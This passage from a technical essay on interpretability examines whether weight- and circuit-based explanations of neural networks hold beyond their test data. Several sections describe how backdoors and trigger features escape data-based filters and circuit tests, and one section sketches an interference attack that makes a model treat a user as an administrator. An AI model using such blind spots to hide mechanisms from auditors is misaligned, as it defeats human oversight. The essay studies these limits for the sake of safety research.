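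One mask used only edge pixels that are active in fewer than 1 percent of the images. A test set would rarely trigger this weakness, but it was visible in the weights, and successful attacks confirmed it.

### Where the exactness stops

The eigenvector formula describes one layer exactly, for every input vector x. In the digit classifier, the steps before and after the layer are linear, so the formula covers everything up to the logits. In a transformer, the attention and normalisation before the layer produce x, and the formula does not specify which texts produce which x.

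The formula is also exact only if it keeps all its terms, and each output may have hundreds. Pearce and colleagues keep the few with the largest eigenvalues. They justify this with a dataset claim, that test accuracy falls by about 0.01 percent when a handful remain. If we drop the smaller term of the two-input neuron, 2.25(x₁ + x₂)² remains. For inputs that are never negative, like the brightness of a pixel, this is at most 12.5 percent too high. But for the input (3, −2), the neuron outputs −4 and the shortened formula gives 2.25. The signs disagree in about a fifth of all input directions, none of which appear in a dataset of non-negative inputs.

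One can instead bound the error for all inputs. If λ is the largest discarded eigenvalue in absolute value, the shortened formula is off by at most |λ| times the squared length of x. For the neuron, that is half the squared length, or 6.5 at (3, −2), where the actual error is 6.25. Pearce and colleagues suggest that such bounds could lead to better safety guarantees, but do not prove any for their trained networks. Such a bound would be useful only if the discarded eigenvalues were small compared with the margin by which the network makes its decisions.

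The results on language models depend on data in another way. The method requires an output direction, and in deeper models the researchers took theirs from sparse autoencoders trained on the model's activity. In a six-layer model trained on children's stories, they describe a small circuit that reverses sentiment after words such as "not". Two eigenvectors reproduce the activation of its "not good" feature with a correlation of 0.66. They say they cherry-picked this example, but in larger models two eigenvectors were enough for a correlation above 0.75 for most features. They computed those correlations only over inputs on which the feature was active, and the fit was generally worse on other inputs. A claim that a feature never activates outside its usual context would require a good fit on those other inputs.

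### Deeper networks

The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) ranks interpretability as the least developed area it covers apart from tokenization. Some work on deeper networks repeats the eigenvector step. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) treat each eigenvector of the last layer as an output direction for the layer before. With 300 dimensions, this gives up to 90,000 input patterns per digit for two layers and would give 27 million for three. They doubt that this method alone will be useful for realistic models.

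A stack of L bilinear layers computes a polynomial of degree up to 2ᴸ. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that works through the stack one layer at a time and finds the directions that matter to the whole polynomial, without listing the patterns. In a three-layer network that reads house numbers from photographs, the researchers could discard about 70 percent of the dimensions without losing accuracy. Similar networks with ordinary ReLU layers reached 87.3 percent accuracy, compared with 85.4 percent for the bilinear networks.

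Dooms and colleagues' method also guarantees that the coefficients of the shortened polynomial stay within a chosen distance of the original's. This limits the error in the outputs, but for three layers the limit can grow with the eighth power of the input's length. They leave bounding the loss, the measure of error used in training, to future work.

In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) extend the algebra to attention. They replace softmax with a product of two linear attention patterns, which makes the whole network a polynomial. They then compute a similarity score for two networks from their weights. A score of 1 means that one network's output is the same positive multiple of the other's on every possible input. This claim involves no dataset, but two networks trained separately will hardly ever score exactly 1.

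Any lower score is an average over random Gaussian inputs, so it is a distributional claim. The two-input neuron and its shortened formula score 0.994, even though their signs disagree in a fifth of all directions.

The score can still detect changes that ordinary tests miss. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a one-layer image classifier to answer "9" whenever a small black diamond appeared in a corner. The trigger worked 96 percent of the time, and accuracy on clean images stayed at 81 percent. They then took versions of the model from before and after this attack and measured how much more similar, on average, versions were within each group than between the two groups. The difference was 0.09 when they compared outputs on clean images, 0.24 when they compared the weights, and 0.43 when they compared only the weights for the digit 9. But the test requires versions from before the attack,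 so an auditor who receives only a finished model can't run it.

These methods require developers to build their models differently, though the performance penalty may be small. In *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, Riggs (2026) trained language models of about 500 million parameters and found that the version with bilinear layers and bilinear attention needed about 4 percent more training data to reach the same loss. Riggs estimates that the true difference is between 15 percent worse and 10 percent better. The models also normalise their attention inputs, so a small part of each is not a polynomial. It may also be possible to convert existing models. Pearce and colleagues turned the MLPs of a 1.1-billion-parameter model into bilinear ones by further training, which raised its loss by about 0.05.

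For standard transformers, the exact descriptions apply only to particular inputs. *TensorLens* (2026) expresses an entire transformer, including its MLPs and normalisation, as one linear operator, but the operator is different for each input. Each operator can explain what the model did with a given prompt, but not what the model would do with all prompts.

Even an explanation of a single weight may depend on data. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight matters, and they tested the rule on ten fresh samples of text. In two models trained to have mostly zero weights, 15 and 9.6 percent of the sampled nonzero weights had a rule that held up reliably. In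 two ordinary models, the figures were 1.5 and 0.4 percent. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim attribute the difficulty of interpreting weights in ordinary models to superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so a single weight is used for many features.

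## Why superposition makes weight readings depend on data

Superposition also obstructs the most direct way to use interpretability to support a claim about everything a model might do, which is to list all of the model's features. Features are the properties of the input that a model represents internally, often as directions in activation space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) proposes such a list as a way to establish that a model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate people. The list would act as a "universal quantifier over the fundamental units of neural network computation". Researchers could use it to show that certain mechanisms don't exist, and they might also find dangers that nobody had thought to test for.

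Elhage and colleagues add a caveat. They don't expect the list to be free of unpleasant features, because a model that represents the world has to represent bad behaviour too. A model that can follow the plot of *Othello* needs some representation of deceit. A more useful claim would be that no feature for deceptive behaviour takes part in certain circuits. If F is the set of those features and C is the set of components in the circuits that matter, the claim is roughly

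w(f, c) = 0 for every f in F and every c in C,

where w(f, c) is the virtual weight from f to c. Proving this takes more than a list of features, since it also requires the weights between them, and superposition makes almost all of those weights differ from zero.

If each neuron represented one feature, a list of neurons would be a list of features. Elhage and colleagues consider training models without superposition, or finding the features after training, as sparse autoencoders try to do. Removing superposition is easy in toy networks, but they expect it to make language models much worse. Language models store information about many rare things, including people whose names probably appear less than once in a million tokens, and superposition lets them do this using little capacity. Elhage and colleagues also doubt that explaining a model on one narrow kind of text at a time is enough,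 and argue that safety claims need accounts that hold over the full distribution and outside it.

### Five features in two dimensions

Suppose a network must pass five features, A to E, through a layer with only two dimensions. It can give each feature a direction of length 1, with neighbouring directions 72 degrees apart, like the corners of a pentagon. If W is the matrix whose columns are these directions, the network squeezes the features x into two numbers and tries to recover them:

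x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Each entry of WᵀW is the virtual weight from one feature to one output, and it equals the cosine of the angle between two directions.

| From | to A | to B | to C | to D | to E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| B | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 |
| C | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| D | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 |
| E | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 |

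The task requires only the five 1s. The other twenty weights are there because five directions in a plane can't all be perpendicular.

If the training data never contains two features at once, these extra weights do no damage. If b is −0.31 for every output and A is present with value 1, output A is 0.69, outputs B and E are 0.31 − 0.31 = 0, and the ReLU sets the negative totals for C and D to 0. Removing any of the twenty extra weights would not change the outputs on the training data, although half of them are almost as large as the useful ones.

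When A and C are both present, output B is 0.31 + 0.31 − 0.31 = 0.31, while outputs A and C are both ReLU(1 − 0.81 − 0.31) = 0. The output therefore indicates B, which is absent, and not A or C. Later layers couldn't correct the mistake, because the directions of A and C sum to a shorter vector pointing exactly along B. So the claim "output B is positive only if B is present" holds for every input with a single feature but not for this one.

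### Useful weights and interference

Virtual weights like the twenty extra ones are called interference weights. They exist because features overlap, and they are useless or harmful on the training data. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) discuss two ways to make this definition precise. One compares the actual weights with those of an ideal network that has room for every feature. The other removes a weight and measures how the loss changes.

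In the pentagon, both definitions pick out the same twenty weights. But the first requires knowing the ideal network, which nobody knows for a language model, and the second requires a dataset. If the training data contained A and C together, the weight from A to B would still be 0.31, but it would be harmful instead of harmless.

A weight's size doesn't reliably show whether it is useful or the result of interference. Olah and colleagues built a toy network with 128 features in 16 dimensions, in which the useful weights and the interference weights covered much the same range of sizes. In a simpler toy network, they could tell the two apart by training it twice from different random starting points. The useful weights were positive both times, while the interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other.

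### "IN" and "utions"

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference in a language model that Anthropic had trained on ordinary text and code. The model has one layer, 2.9 million parameters and no normalisation, so the path expansion applies directly to everything except the MLP. They approximated the MLP with 4,096 learned features and added a correction for whatever the features missed. They then wrote out every virtual weight between tokens, positions, features and logits. There were about 331 million, more than 100 times the number of parameters.

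In one of their examples, the model has to predict "E" after the token "IN" in the word ACETYLCHOLINE. The largest direct weight from "IN" raises the logit of "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. Other parts of the model outweigh this effect, so it barely changes the prediction.

Turner and colleagues score each weight in two ways. Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when they remove the weight. Take a weight w from a source with activity s to token j, and let p be the probability that the model gives to j. At one position in a text, removing the weight changes the loss by

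ln(1 − p(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw · [j is the correct token],

where the bracket is 1 if j is correct and 0 if not. For "IN" and "utions", the bracket is always 0. Since w is positive, the logarithm is negative, so removing the weight lowers the loss every time "IN" appears. The weight is harmful because of a fact about the training text. In a corpus where "utions" often followed "IN", the same number could be helpful.

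Computing helpfulness for every weight is expensive even in this tiny model. The cheaper score is effectiveness, which estimates how much a weight changes the model's predictions, for better or worse. For a weight that leads directly to a logit, it is

effectiveness = ½ w² · E[s² p(1 − p)],

where E is the average over training text. (Weights that act through features or attention can change many logits at once, and for them the formula uses the variance of those changes under the model's predicted probabilities.) The score approximates the KL divergence between the predictions with and without the weight, a measure that is 0 when the predictions are identical.

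Suppose a source is active, with s = 1, on one token in a thousand. A weight of 2 to a token whose probability is one in a million when the source is active has an effectiveness of about 2 × 10⁻⁹. A weight of 0.5 to a token with a probability of 0.3 is a quarter of the size, but its effectiveness is about 2.6 × 10⁻⁵, or 13,000 times as much.

Sorting by effectiveness made many of the weights easier to read. "E" rose to second place among the weights from "IN", and the other top weights also pointed to plausible continuations in capitals. For a feature that responds to the ends of French words, the largest raw weights pointed to Arabic script, and sorting moved these down the list. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, sorting hardly mattered because the largest weights were already helpful. The most effective weights in the model were overwhelmingly helpful, but helpful and harmful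 weights were mixed in the middle of the range.

### What the filter leaves out

Turner and colleagues then removed weights, starting with the least effective. Removing 70 percent raised the loss on held-out text by about 0.01 nats, so the probability of the correct next token typically fell by about 1 percent. Removing 85 percent raised the loss by less than 0.1 nats. Choosing which weights to remove by size instead raised it far more.

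The resulting model is still too large for anyone to read, since the remaining 15 percent comes to about 50 million weights, 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. A better score probably wouldn't help much, because almost half of a random sample of weights were helpful on average. Turner and colleagues suspect that the weights need units other than tokens and features, perhaps ones that group tokens by language or part of speech.

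The small rise in loss from the filter is also an average. A rise of 0.01 nats could come from no change on 999 tokens out of a thousand and a rise of 10 nats on the other one, which would make the correct token there 22,000 times less likely.

The effectiveness scores are averages over about 537 million tokens of training text. A weight whose source is never active in that text scores exactly zero, however large it is, and is among the first removed. Suppose instead that the source is active once, with s = 1, and that the weight is 1 and leads to a token with probability 0.5. The score is then about 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. The filter that keeps 30 percent of the weights would retain this one, because its threshold is 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, but the filter that keeps 15 percent would discard it, because its threshold is 8 × 10⁻¹⁰.

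This filter could remove a backdoor, as could a ranking by average activity. A feature that detects only the trigger is never active on clean text, so the filter would remove every weight leading out of it.

The full set of virtual weights is the same for every input, but it is too large to read. Filtering makes it easier to read, but the evidence that the filtered set describes the model depends on the data distribution used to gather it.

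### Whether alignment researchers can ignore interference

Olah and colleagues conjecture that we can ignore interference weights for the purposes of alignment. These weights are real connections in the network, but they are essentially noise, and keeping them has no benefit in training. The conjecture is also plausible because a mechanism for deceiving a model's operators would presumably need many weights working together, which accidental overlaps are unlikely to provide.

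They think the conjecture is quite likely true, or at least that interference weights matter much less for alignment than other weights do, but they call for serious scrutiny of it. They also suggest that analysing a whole model through its mechanisms may depend on the conjecture, because if it is false, researchers would have to account for an enormous number of meaningless connections.

The main evidence against ignoring interference comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often slightly, to make a network fail. According to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), interference is small on ordinary inputs but can be significant in the worst case. Its experiments on toy models indicate that superposition can control how robust a network is, and it also tests the idea on ResNet18, an image classifier. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in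 *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, likewise argue that packing information efficiently makes networks vulnerable, because attackers can exploit the resulting arrangement of features.

If B in the pentagon stands for "the user is an administrator", and A and C are two unrelated topics that never appeared together in training, an attacker can make the network treat the user as an administrator by bringing up both topics. This works like a backdoor, although nobody planted it and training never rewarded it. So anyone who claims that no input can get past a safeguard has to account for interference weights.

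This example doesn't refute the conjecture if the conjecture is only about a model's aims, because an attacker can fool a model that has no harmful aim of its own. But a harmful mechanism that stays inactive on the chosen dataset is like interference in that it doesn't reduce the loss there, so researchers who apply the conjecture may discard both.

Larger models make the separation harder. The number of virtual weights grows with the square of the number of features, so ten million features give 10¹⁴ possible connections. Olah and colleagues worry that they will eventually need billions of features, which would give at least 10¹⁸. Testing each connection by removing it is infeasible at that scale, and most of the scores they consider that take less computation are also averages over data. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* avoids the problem by using attribution graphs, which describe a model's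 computation on one prompt at a time.

### Splitting the weights into pieces

Goodfire, an interpretability company, has taken a different approach, which is to split up the weight matrices themselves. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, call their method adversarial parameter decomposition. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces plus a small remainder:

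W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ + Δ.

Each piece is a rank-one matrix, the product of a column vector u_c and a row vector v_c^T. It takes the dot product of the incoming activations with v_c and outputs u_c scaled by the result. A weight matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, which allows for mechanisms that operate on features in superposition.

A second network then reads the model's activations and predicts how much each piece matters at each position in the input text, as an importance g between 0 and 1. A piece with importance 1 is necessary at that position, and one with importance 0 should be removable. One training penalty keeps the number of important pieces low, and another favors splitting pieces that do several unrelated jobs.

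To test the predictions, Bushnaq and colleagues multiply each piece by a mask

m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. If g is 1, the mask is 1 and the piece stays. If g is 0, the mask can take any value, so the piece may be absent, present or partly present. They want the altered weights W′(r) to give nearly the same output as the original ones on an input x, whatever the combination of masks:

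f(x; W′(r)) ≈ f(x; W) for every r.

This claim covers all permitted ablations of the model, but only on the inputs tested. With thousands of pieces, there are too many combinations to check, so during training the method uses some random masks and an optimiser that searches for others that do as much damage as possible. The search is needed because, in decompositions trained only on random masks, an optimiser could find masks that made the output worse than random.

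Comparing outputs after removing all the supposedly unimportant pieces at once can miss important pieces, because their effects can cancel. If one piece adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5, removing both leaves the logit unchanged, but removing either one alone changes it by 5. Bushnaq and colleagues count both pieces as important.

Another reason they give for being so strict is that a looser test could be gamed. For each training text, one could invent a piece that produces the right output on that text and mark it as important only there, then add a final piece so that everything sums to the original weights. Keeping only the important piece for each text would give perfect outputs, but the decomposition would be a lookup table with no relation to how the model works. It fails the stricter test because switching some of the pieces invented for other texts back on disrupts the output.

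A decomposition that passed the test would let researchers combine explanations. If the pieces in S₁ explain the output on one text and those in S₂ explain it on another, a model containing both sets must still work on both texts. Researchers could in principle start with single prompts, move on to a narrow task such as closing brackets, and eventually explain the whole model.

### How well the pieces hold up

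Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They allowed for 38,912 pieces, of which 9,972 remained active, with an average importance above one in a million. About 205 of them mattered at any one position. The cut-off applies to another average over data, so a piece needed only for an extremely rare input could fall below it.

Keeping only the pieces with an importance above zero raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.94. The original model had already reached 2.94 after 12 percent of its training. The decomposition did much worse when an optimiser chose the masks:

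| Steps of the attack | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, setting all the model's weight matrices to zero gives a divergence of about 67. The decomposition therefore fails the requirement that the output stay the same for every r, and an attack of 20 steps would have made it look much better than it is.

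Even so, searching for damaging masks exposes explanations that are too simple. For the sentence "The prince lost his crown", six pieces were enough to predict "his" when everything else was off. But with the same six pieces, the model also predicted "his" in the sentence about a princess. When the search for an explanation included damaging masks, it kept 160 pieces instead of six. This larger explanation was also incomplete, because an attack could still reduce the probability of "his" to 0.38, compared with 0.51 in the original model.

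The method also takes a lot of compute. Judging by its published dimensions, the network that predicts importance has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it is used to explain. Researchers who use its predictions are also relying on a second network they don't understand.

### Why complete robustness is not the goal

Bushnaq and colleagues think a better decomposition could withstand much stronger attacks, but they don't want it to withstand all of them. In a network with superposition, circuits that an input doesn't use still add a little noise to the output. Suppose 10,000 of these circuits each contribute either 0.01 or −0.01, split evenly so that they cancel. An unrestricted attacker can remove all the negative contributions and leave a total of 50, even if the decomposition has correctly identified every mechanism.

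Their tests make this harder by requiring the attacker to use the same masks for a whole batch of texts. Masks that exploit the noise on one text are unlikely to work on the others, so the attacker has to find systematic flaws. They leave open how much robustness is enough, but suggest as a practical standard that a decomposition should survive the ablations researchers are likely to perform, on the inputs those researchers care about.

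This is a sensible standard for editing a model. Someone who removes the pieces related to biology wants the rest of the model to keep working, and is unlikely to pick the one combination of pieces that turns noise into a large error. The standard is less suitable for ruling out a backdoor. Bushnaq and colleagues accept that unused circuits contribute slightly to the output and say that this matters only in exponentially rare cases, but an attacker may be searching for one of those cases.

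Weights also may not be sums of separate mechanisms. Olah and colleagues describe a network that has to double two features and stores them as opposite directions along a single dimension. A single weight of 2 doubles both features, so it isn't the sum of a 2 for each. One could treat the shared weight as a single mechanism here, but they think that becomes less natural when features share their weights only partly. Turner and colleagues add that the pieces of a decomposition have virtual weights between them, and expect these to contain similar interference.

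Even an explanation that is perfectly robust to ablation might not hold for every input. The importance network learned from ordinary text, and the attacks changed the model's weights while it processed the same kind of text. A piece that the importance network marks as removable could matter on an unusual prompt, and no search over masks would reveal this unless the inputs included that prompt.

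## Circuits found on a dataset

Most interpretability researchers study one behaviour at a time rather than trying to explain all of a model's weights. They write prompts that bring out the behaviour and look for the circuit that produces it on those prompts. This work has led to some of the most detailed accounts of what happens inside language models, but the evidence for each account comes from a particular set of prompts.

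### How researchers find a circuit

The details vary, but the procedure usually goes like this:

1. Choose a task, write prompts for it and choose a score. A common score is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a particular wrong one.
2. Choose replacement values for ablated components, such as zero, an average, or the component's activity on another prompt. Using another prompt's activity is called patching.
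3. Ablate one component at a time and record how the score changes on each prompt.
4. Average those changes over the prompts and keep the components with the largest averages. These form the circuit.
5. Ablate everything outside the circuit at once, and compare the average score of what remains with the full model's.

Let Y(x, m) be the score on prompt x when component e has activity m, and let e(x′) be the component's activity on the replacement prompt x′. The effect of patching e on one prompt is

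S(e, x, x′) = Y(x, e(x′)) − Y(x, e(x)).

Step 4 averages S over n pairs of prompts. Researchers often report faithfulness as the ratio F(C)/F(M), where F(C) is the circuit's average score and F(M) is the model's.

The result depends on the data through the prompts, the replacement values and the averages. Suppose a component outputs 5 on every prompt in the dataset. Replacing its output with the average changes nothing, so the component looks irrelevant, even if the model would fail with that output set to zero.

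A circuit can have a high average score and still give the wrong answer on some prompts. Suppose a model scores 3 on each of 100 prompts, so it makes the right name about 20 times as likely as the wrong one. One head contributes 5 on the last prompt and nothing on the others, so its average effect is 0.05. If researchers keep only components with an average effect above 0.1, they drop this head. The remaining circuit scores 3 on 99 prompts and −2 on the last, where it makes the wrong name about seven times as likely as the right one. Its average score is 2.95, so its faithfulness is 98 percent. If it scored 3.05 on the other 99 prompts, the errors would almost cancel and its faithfulness would round to 100 percent.

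A head that responds only to a backdoor's trigger would disappear in the same way. Filtering by effectiveness also discards the virtual weights that only a trigger would use.

### The indirect-object circuit

The best-known circuit in a language model comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. A simple rule finds it: list the names, remove any name that appears twice, and output the one left.

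Wang and colleagues generated prompts by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these prompts, the model preferred the right name 99.3 percent of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. They replaced a head's activity with its average on prompts that used the same template but three unrelated names. Averaging over the original prompts would have preserved the repetition of one name, which was part of the information they wanted to remove.

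They then worked backwards from the output. A few late heads, which they called name movers, attended to "Mary" and copied it. Other heads directed the name movers' attention away from "John", using information from earlier heads that detected that "John" was repeated. The final circuit had 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven groups. Wang and colleagues did not ablate the MLPs, so the circuit covers only the attention heads.

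The circuit scored 87 percent of the model's average logit difference. A smaller version, without some of the groups of heads, came closer to the model's score, with a gap of 0.1 instead of 0.46, but it left out heads that the model can fall back on. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers at once, the model's score fell by only 5 percent because other heads took over the copying.

For this reason, they also required a circuit to be complete. If C is the circuit and M is the model, removing the same set of heads K from both should leave similar scores, so

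|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

should be small for every K. The gap was small when they chose K at random or removed a whole group of heads. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, they found gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87 percent of the model's original score. As with the adversarial ablations of parameters, random tests had made the explanation look better than it was.

Later work found that the published circuit also pooled different cases. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, a 2024 paper that traces learned features instead of whole heads, largely agrees with Wang and colleagues about the parts involved, but describes subtle differences between the mechanisms for prompts starting with "Mary and John" and those starting with "John and Mary". Published circuits may also contain unnecessary parts. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis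 in LLMs* reports that removing 20 percent of the connections from two of the circuits it examined barely affected how well they approximated the model.

Researchers still use the indirect-object circuit to test new ideas about ablation. For example, *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) uses it because Wang and colleagues had settled which heads have which roles long before the new experiments.

### Testing a hypothesis by swapping activations

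A circuit is a list of parts, but researchers usually also want to claim that those parts carry out a particular algorithm. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, also from 2022, gives a way to test such claims. Each claim must match parts of the model to steps of a simpler algorithm. This matching implies which activations we can swap between inputs without affecting the behaviour.

Suppose a network reads three numbers, and we think component A checks whether the first exceeds 3, B checks whether the second does, and D checks whether either does. The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both pass the first check, so A's activation on one should work equally well on the other. The third number has no role in the hypothesis, so we can replace it with the third number from any input.

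Causal scrubbing makes many such swaps at once. It starts at the output and works back towards the input, and at each step it picks a random input from the dataset that the hypothesis treats as equivalent. The hypothesis does well if the average score barely changes:

E[score after the swaps] ≈ E[original score].

Redwood Research prefers swapping activations to ablating them with zeros or averages, because zeros and averages can put a network into states it never normally enters. Swapping also tests whether an activation carries information needed for the task, which is more relevant than whether the model would work without the component.

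The test still depends on the dataset, because all the swapped activations come from it. Suppose we claim that the trigger neuron's output carries no information. The test would replace the neuron's output on one string with its output on another. If the dataset doesn't contain the trigger, both outputs are 0 and the false claim passes perfectly. Redwood Research expects later arguments to overturn some explanations, and says that the test cannot eliminate every incorrect hypothesis.

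### The worst ordinary prompts

*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looked for the inputs on which three published circuits differed most from the full models, since averages can hide large differences on individual inputs. The three were the indirect-object circuit; a "greater-than" circuit, with which GPT-2 small completes a range of years with a later year; and a "docstring" circuit, with which a four-layer model predicts the next parameter in a Python function's documentation.

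They ran each circuit on a million pairs of prompts, in which the second prompt supplied the activations for everything outside the circuit. In one experiment, they paired prompts freely. In another, they matched the pairs as the original datasets had, so that, for example, both indirect-object prompts mentioned the same place and object. They measured the KL divergence between the model's predictions and the circuit's:

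| Circuit | Matched pairs: mean | Matched pairs: 99th percentile | Matched pairs: maximum | Free pairs: mean | Free pairs: maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 | 5.15 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 | 3.91 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 2.09 | 5.31 |

A divergence of 0.59 means that the model typically gives the tokens it predicts 1.8 times the probability that the circuit gives them. At a divergence of 8.83, the factor is about 6,800.

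The prompts that produced the worst results look harmless. In one, Jacob gives a necklace and the correct recipient is Stephen. The model predicts "Stephen", but the circuit confidently predicts "Jacob". Kisses and necklaces were especially common among the failures, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit may become active only in romantic contexts. The dataset has only eight objects, so it may not cover other kinds of failure.

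Some of the failures reflect the replacement prompt as much as the circuit. When the researchers paired prompts freely, five of the ten worst indirect-object pairs shared one replacement prompt, and seven of the ten worst docstring pairs also shared one. Wang and colleagues had instead replaced values with averages, which are less likely to introduce a misleading name. But the failures on matched pairs are harder to dismiss, because those replacements differed from the original prompts only in details that the task required to vary.

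The greater-than circuit did much better. Even on its ten worst matched pairs, its most likely answers were all valid years, so a circuit with a good average doesn't always have a bad worst case.

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also worked out how much such a sample can establish. To bound the p-th percentile of the divergence, draw n independent samples, sort them, and take the one at rank (p + ε)n, rounded up, where ε is a safety margin. This value is at least as high as the true percentile with probability

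at least 1 − exp(−2nε²).

An exact calculation shows that 1,049 samples are enough to bound the 99th percentile with 95 percent confidence, if ε is 0.005. This takes little compute, but the bound doesn't cover the worst 1 percent of cases. Bounding every input requires a different method, such as certifying the circuit over a region.

### Prompts that break the rule

Wang and colleagues' rule should fail if both names appear twice. They tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the clause in which John gives something to someone. GPT-2 small then preferred the wrong name 23 percent of the time, compared with 0.7 percent on the original prompts. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, it did so only 0.4 percent of the time, so the added length did not cause the errors. The circuit helped them predict a weakness outside the dataset, although they acknowledge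 that someone could have found it without the circuit.

They ran these prompts only on the full model. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran similar ones on the circuit as well, with 200 prompts of each kind:

| Prompts | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
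| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| "Mary" appears twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| "Mary" appears three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The model did worse on the new prompts, but the circuit did well on all of them, including those on which its supposed algorithm should fail. The circuit therefore explained the model less well on these prompts than on the original ones. A test that measured only the circuit's performance on the task would still count this result as a success.

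Nainani and colleagues traced the difference to the ablation procedure. On the original prompts, "John" is the only repeated name, so the circuit includes a path to the repetition-detecting heads from the second "John" but not from other words. When "Mary" is repeated too, the full model detects both repetitions, and one of the heads that should suppress "John" divides its attention between the two names. In the circuit, ablation effectively supplies the answer by removing the path from the second "Mary", so the same head attends mainly to the second "John" and steers the circuit away from "John", the wrong answer.

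Nainani and colleagues then searched for circuits on the new prompts. The circuits they found used all the same heads as the original and shared 92 and 85 percent of its connections. Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. The list of heads did, but the published connections and the three-step rule did not generalise as well. A paper that reports a circuit usually makes claims about the heads, the connections and the rule together, and these claims can hold over different sets of inputs.

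### Simplified models outside their data

To learn what a single head does, researchers often simplify it, for example by keeping only the few directions along which its activations vary most. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tests whether such simplifications still match the original model on unfamiliar inputs.

Researchers trained small transformers to close brackets correctly in sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The models handled new bracket structures almost perfectly, and got about 75 percent right when the nesting was deeper than in training. The researchers then simplified the vectors that determine attention in the second layer, using directions computed from 1,000 training sequences. With only four dimensions left, the simplified model nearly always made the same predictions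 as the original on familiar structures. On new structures, it often made mistakes where the original was correct.

Another simplification erred in the opposite direction. It made the second layer give all its attention to the highest-scoring bracket, a change that doesn't depend on any data. The simplified model matched the original on familiar and new structures but was slightly more accurate on deeper nesting, so someone who relied on it would expect the original to succeed in some cases where it fails.

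Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in models trained to complete Java code. One head seemed to copy words from earlier in the text. Simplifying it left 75 percent of the predictions for repeated words unchanged in Java, but as few as 61 percent in programming languages the model had not seen. They found no clear gap for more deeply nested Java code, so unfamiliar inputs don't always expose a difference.

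These gaps probably arise because a direction can vary little in the training data and still matter on other data. Computing the directions from more varied data might help, but Friedman and colleagues point out that a weakly represented feature could still be lost. They also simplified only one component at a time, in small models. Simplifying a whole circuit might cause larger errors.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

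Even on inputs where a circuit works perfectly, it may not be the only one that does. Consider two formulas for XOR, the function that outputs 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1:

(a − b)² and a + b − 2ab.

The two formulas agree on all four pairs of bits, so testing on bits cannot show which one a network uses. They differ on other numbers, such as a = b = 0.5, where the first gives 0 and the second gives 0.5. Statisticians call an explanation non-identifiable if the available evidence cannot single it out, however much of it there is.

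*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) tested how often more than one explanation fits the same network. It trained networks on simple logical functions, and the networks were small enough for the researchers to list every candidate explanation. They tried two approaches: finding a circuit and then interpreting it, and choosing an algorithm and then looking for it in the network. Both left several explanations that fitted equally well.

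*Which Circuit is it?*, a series of essays, examines subcircuits of a tiny network trained to compute XOR. Two of them, numbers 34 and 44, matched the full network equally well, even on noisy inputs and inputs far from the training data. In *poking and editing the circuits*, the researchers therefore changed the activity of individual neurons. Number 34 predicted the effects slightly better when they changed neurons that the subcircuit shares with the full network and kept the activity within its normal range. More extreme changes to the shared neurons revealed little, probably because they pushed the neurons to the flat ends of their activation function.

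Setting neurons outside the subcircuits to normal values had little effect on the network's behaviour, but setting them to extreme values disrupted it, and neither subcircuit could account for the disruption. The neurons that the explanation left out were therefore irrelevant only while their activity stayed near its usual range.

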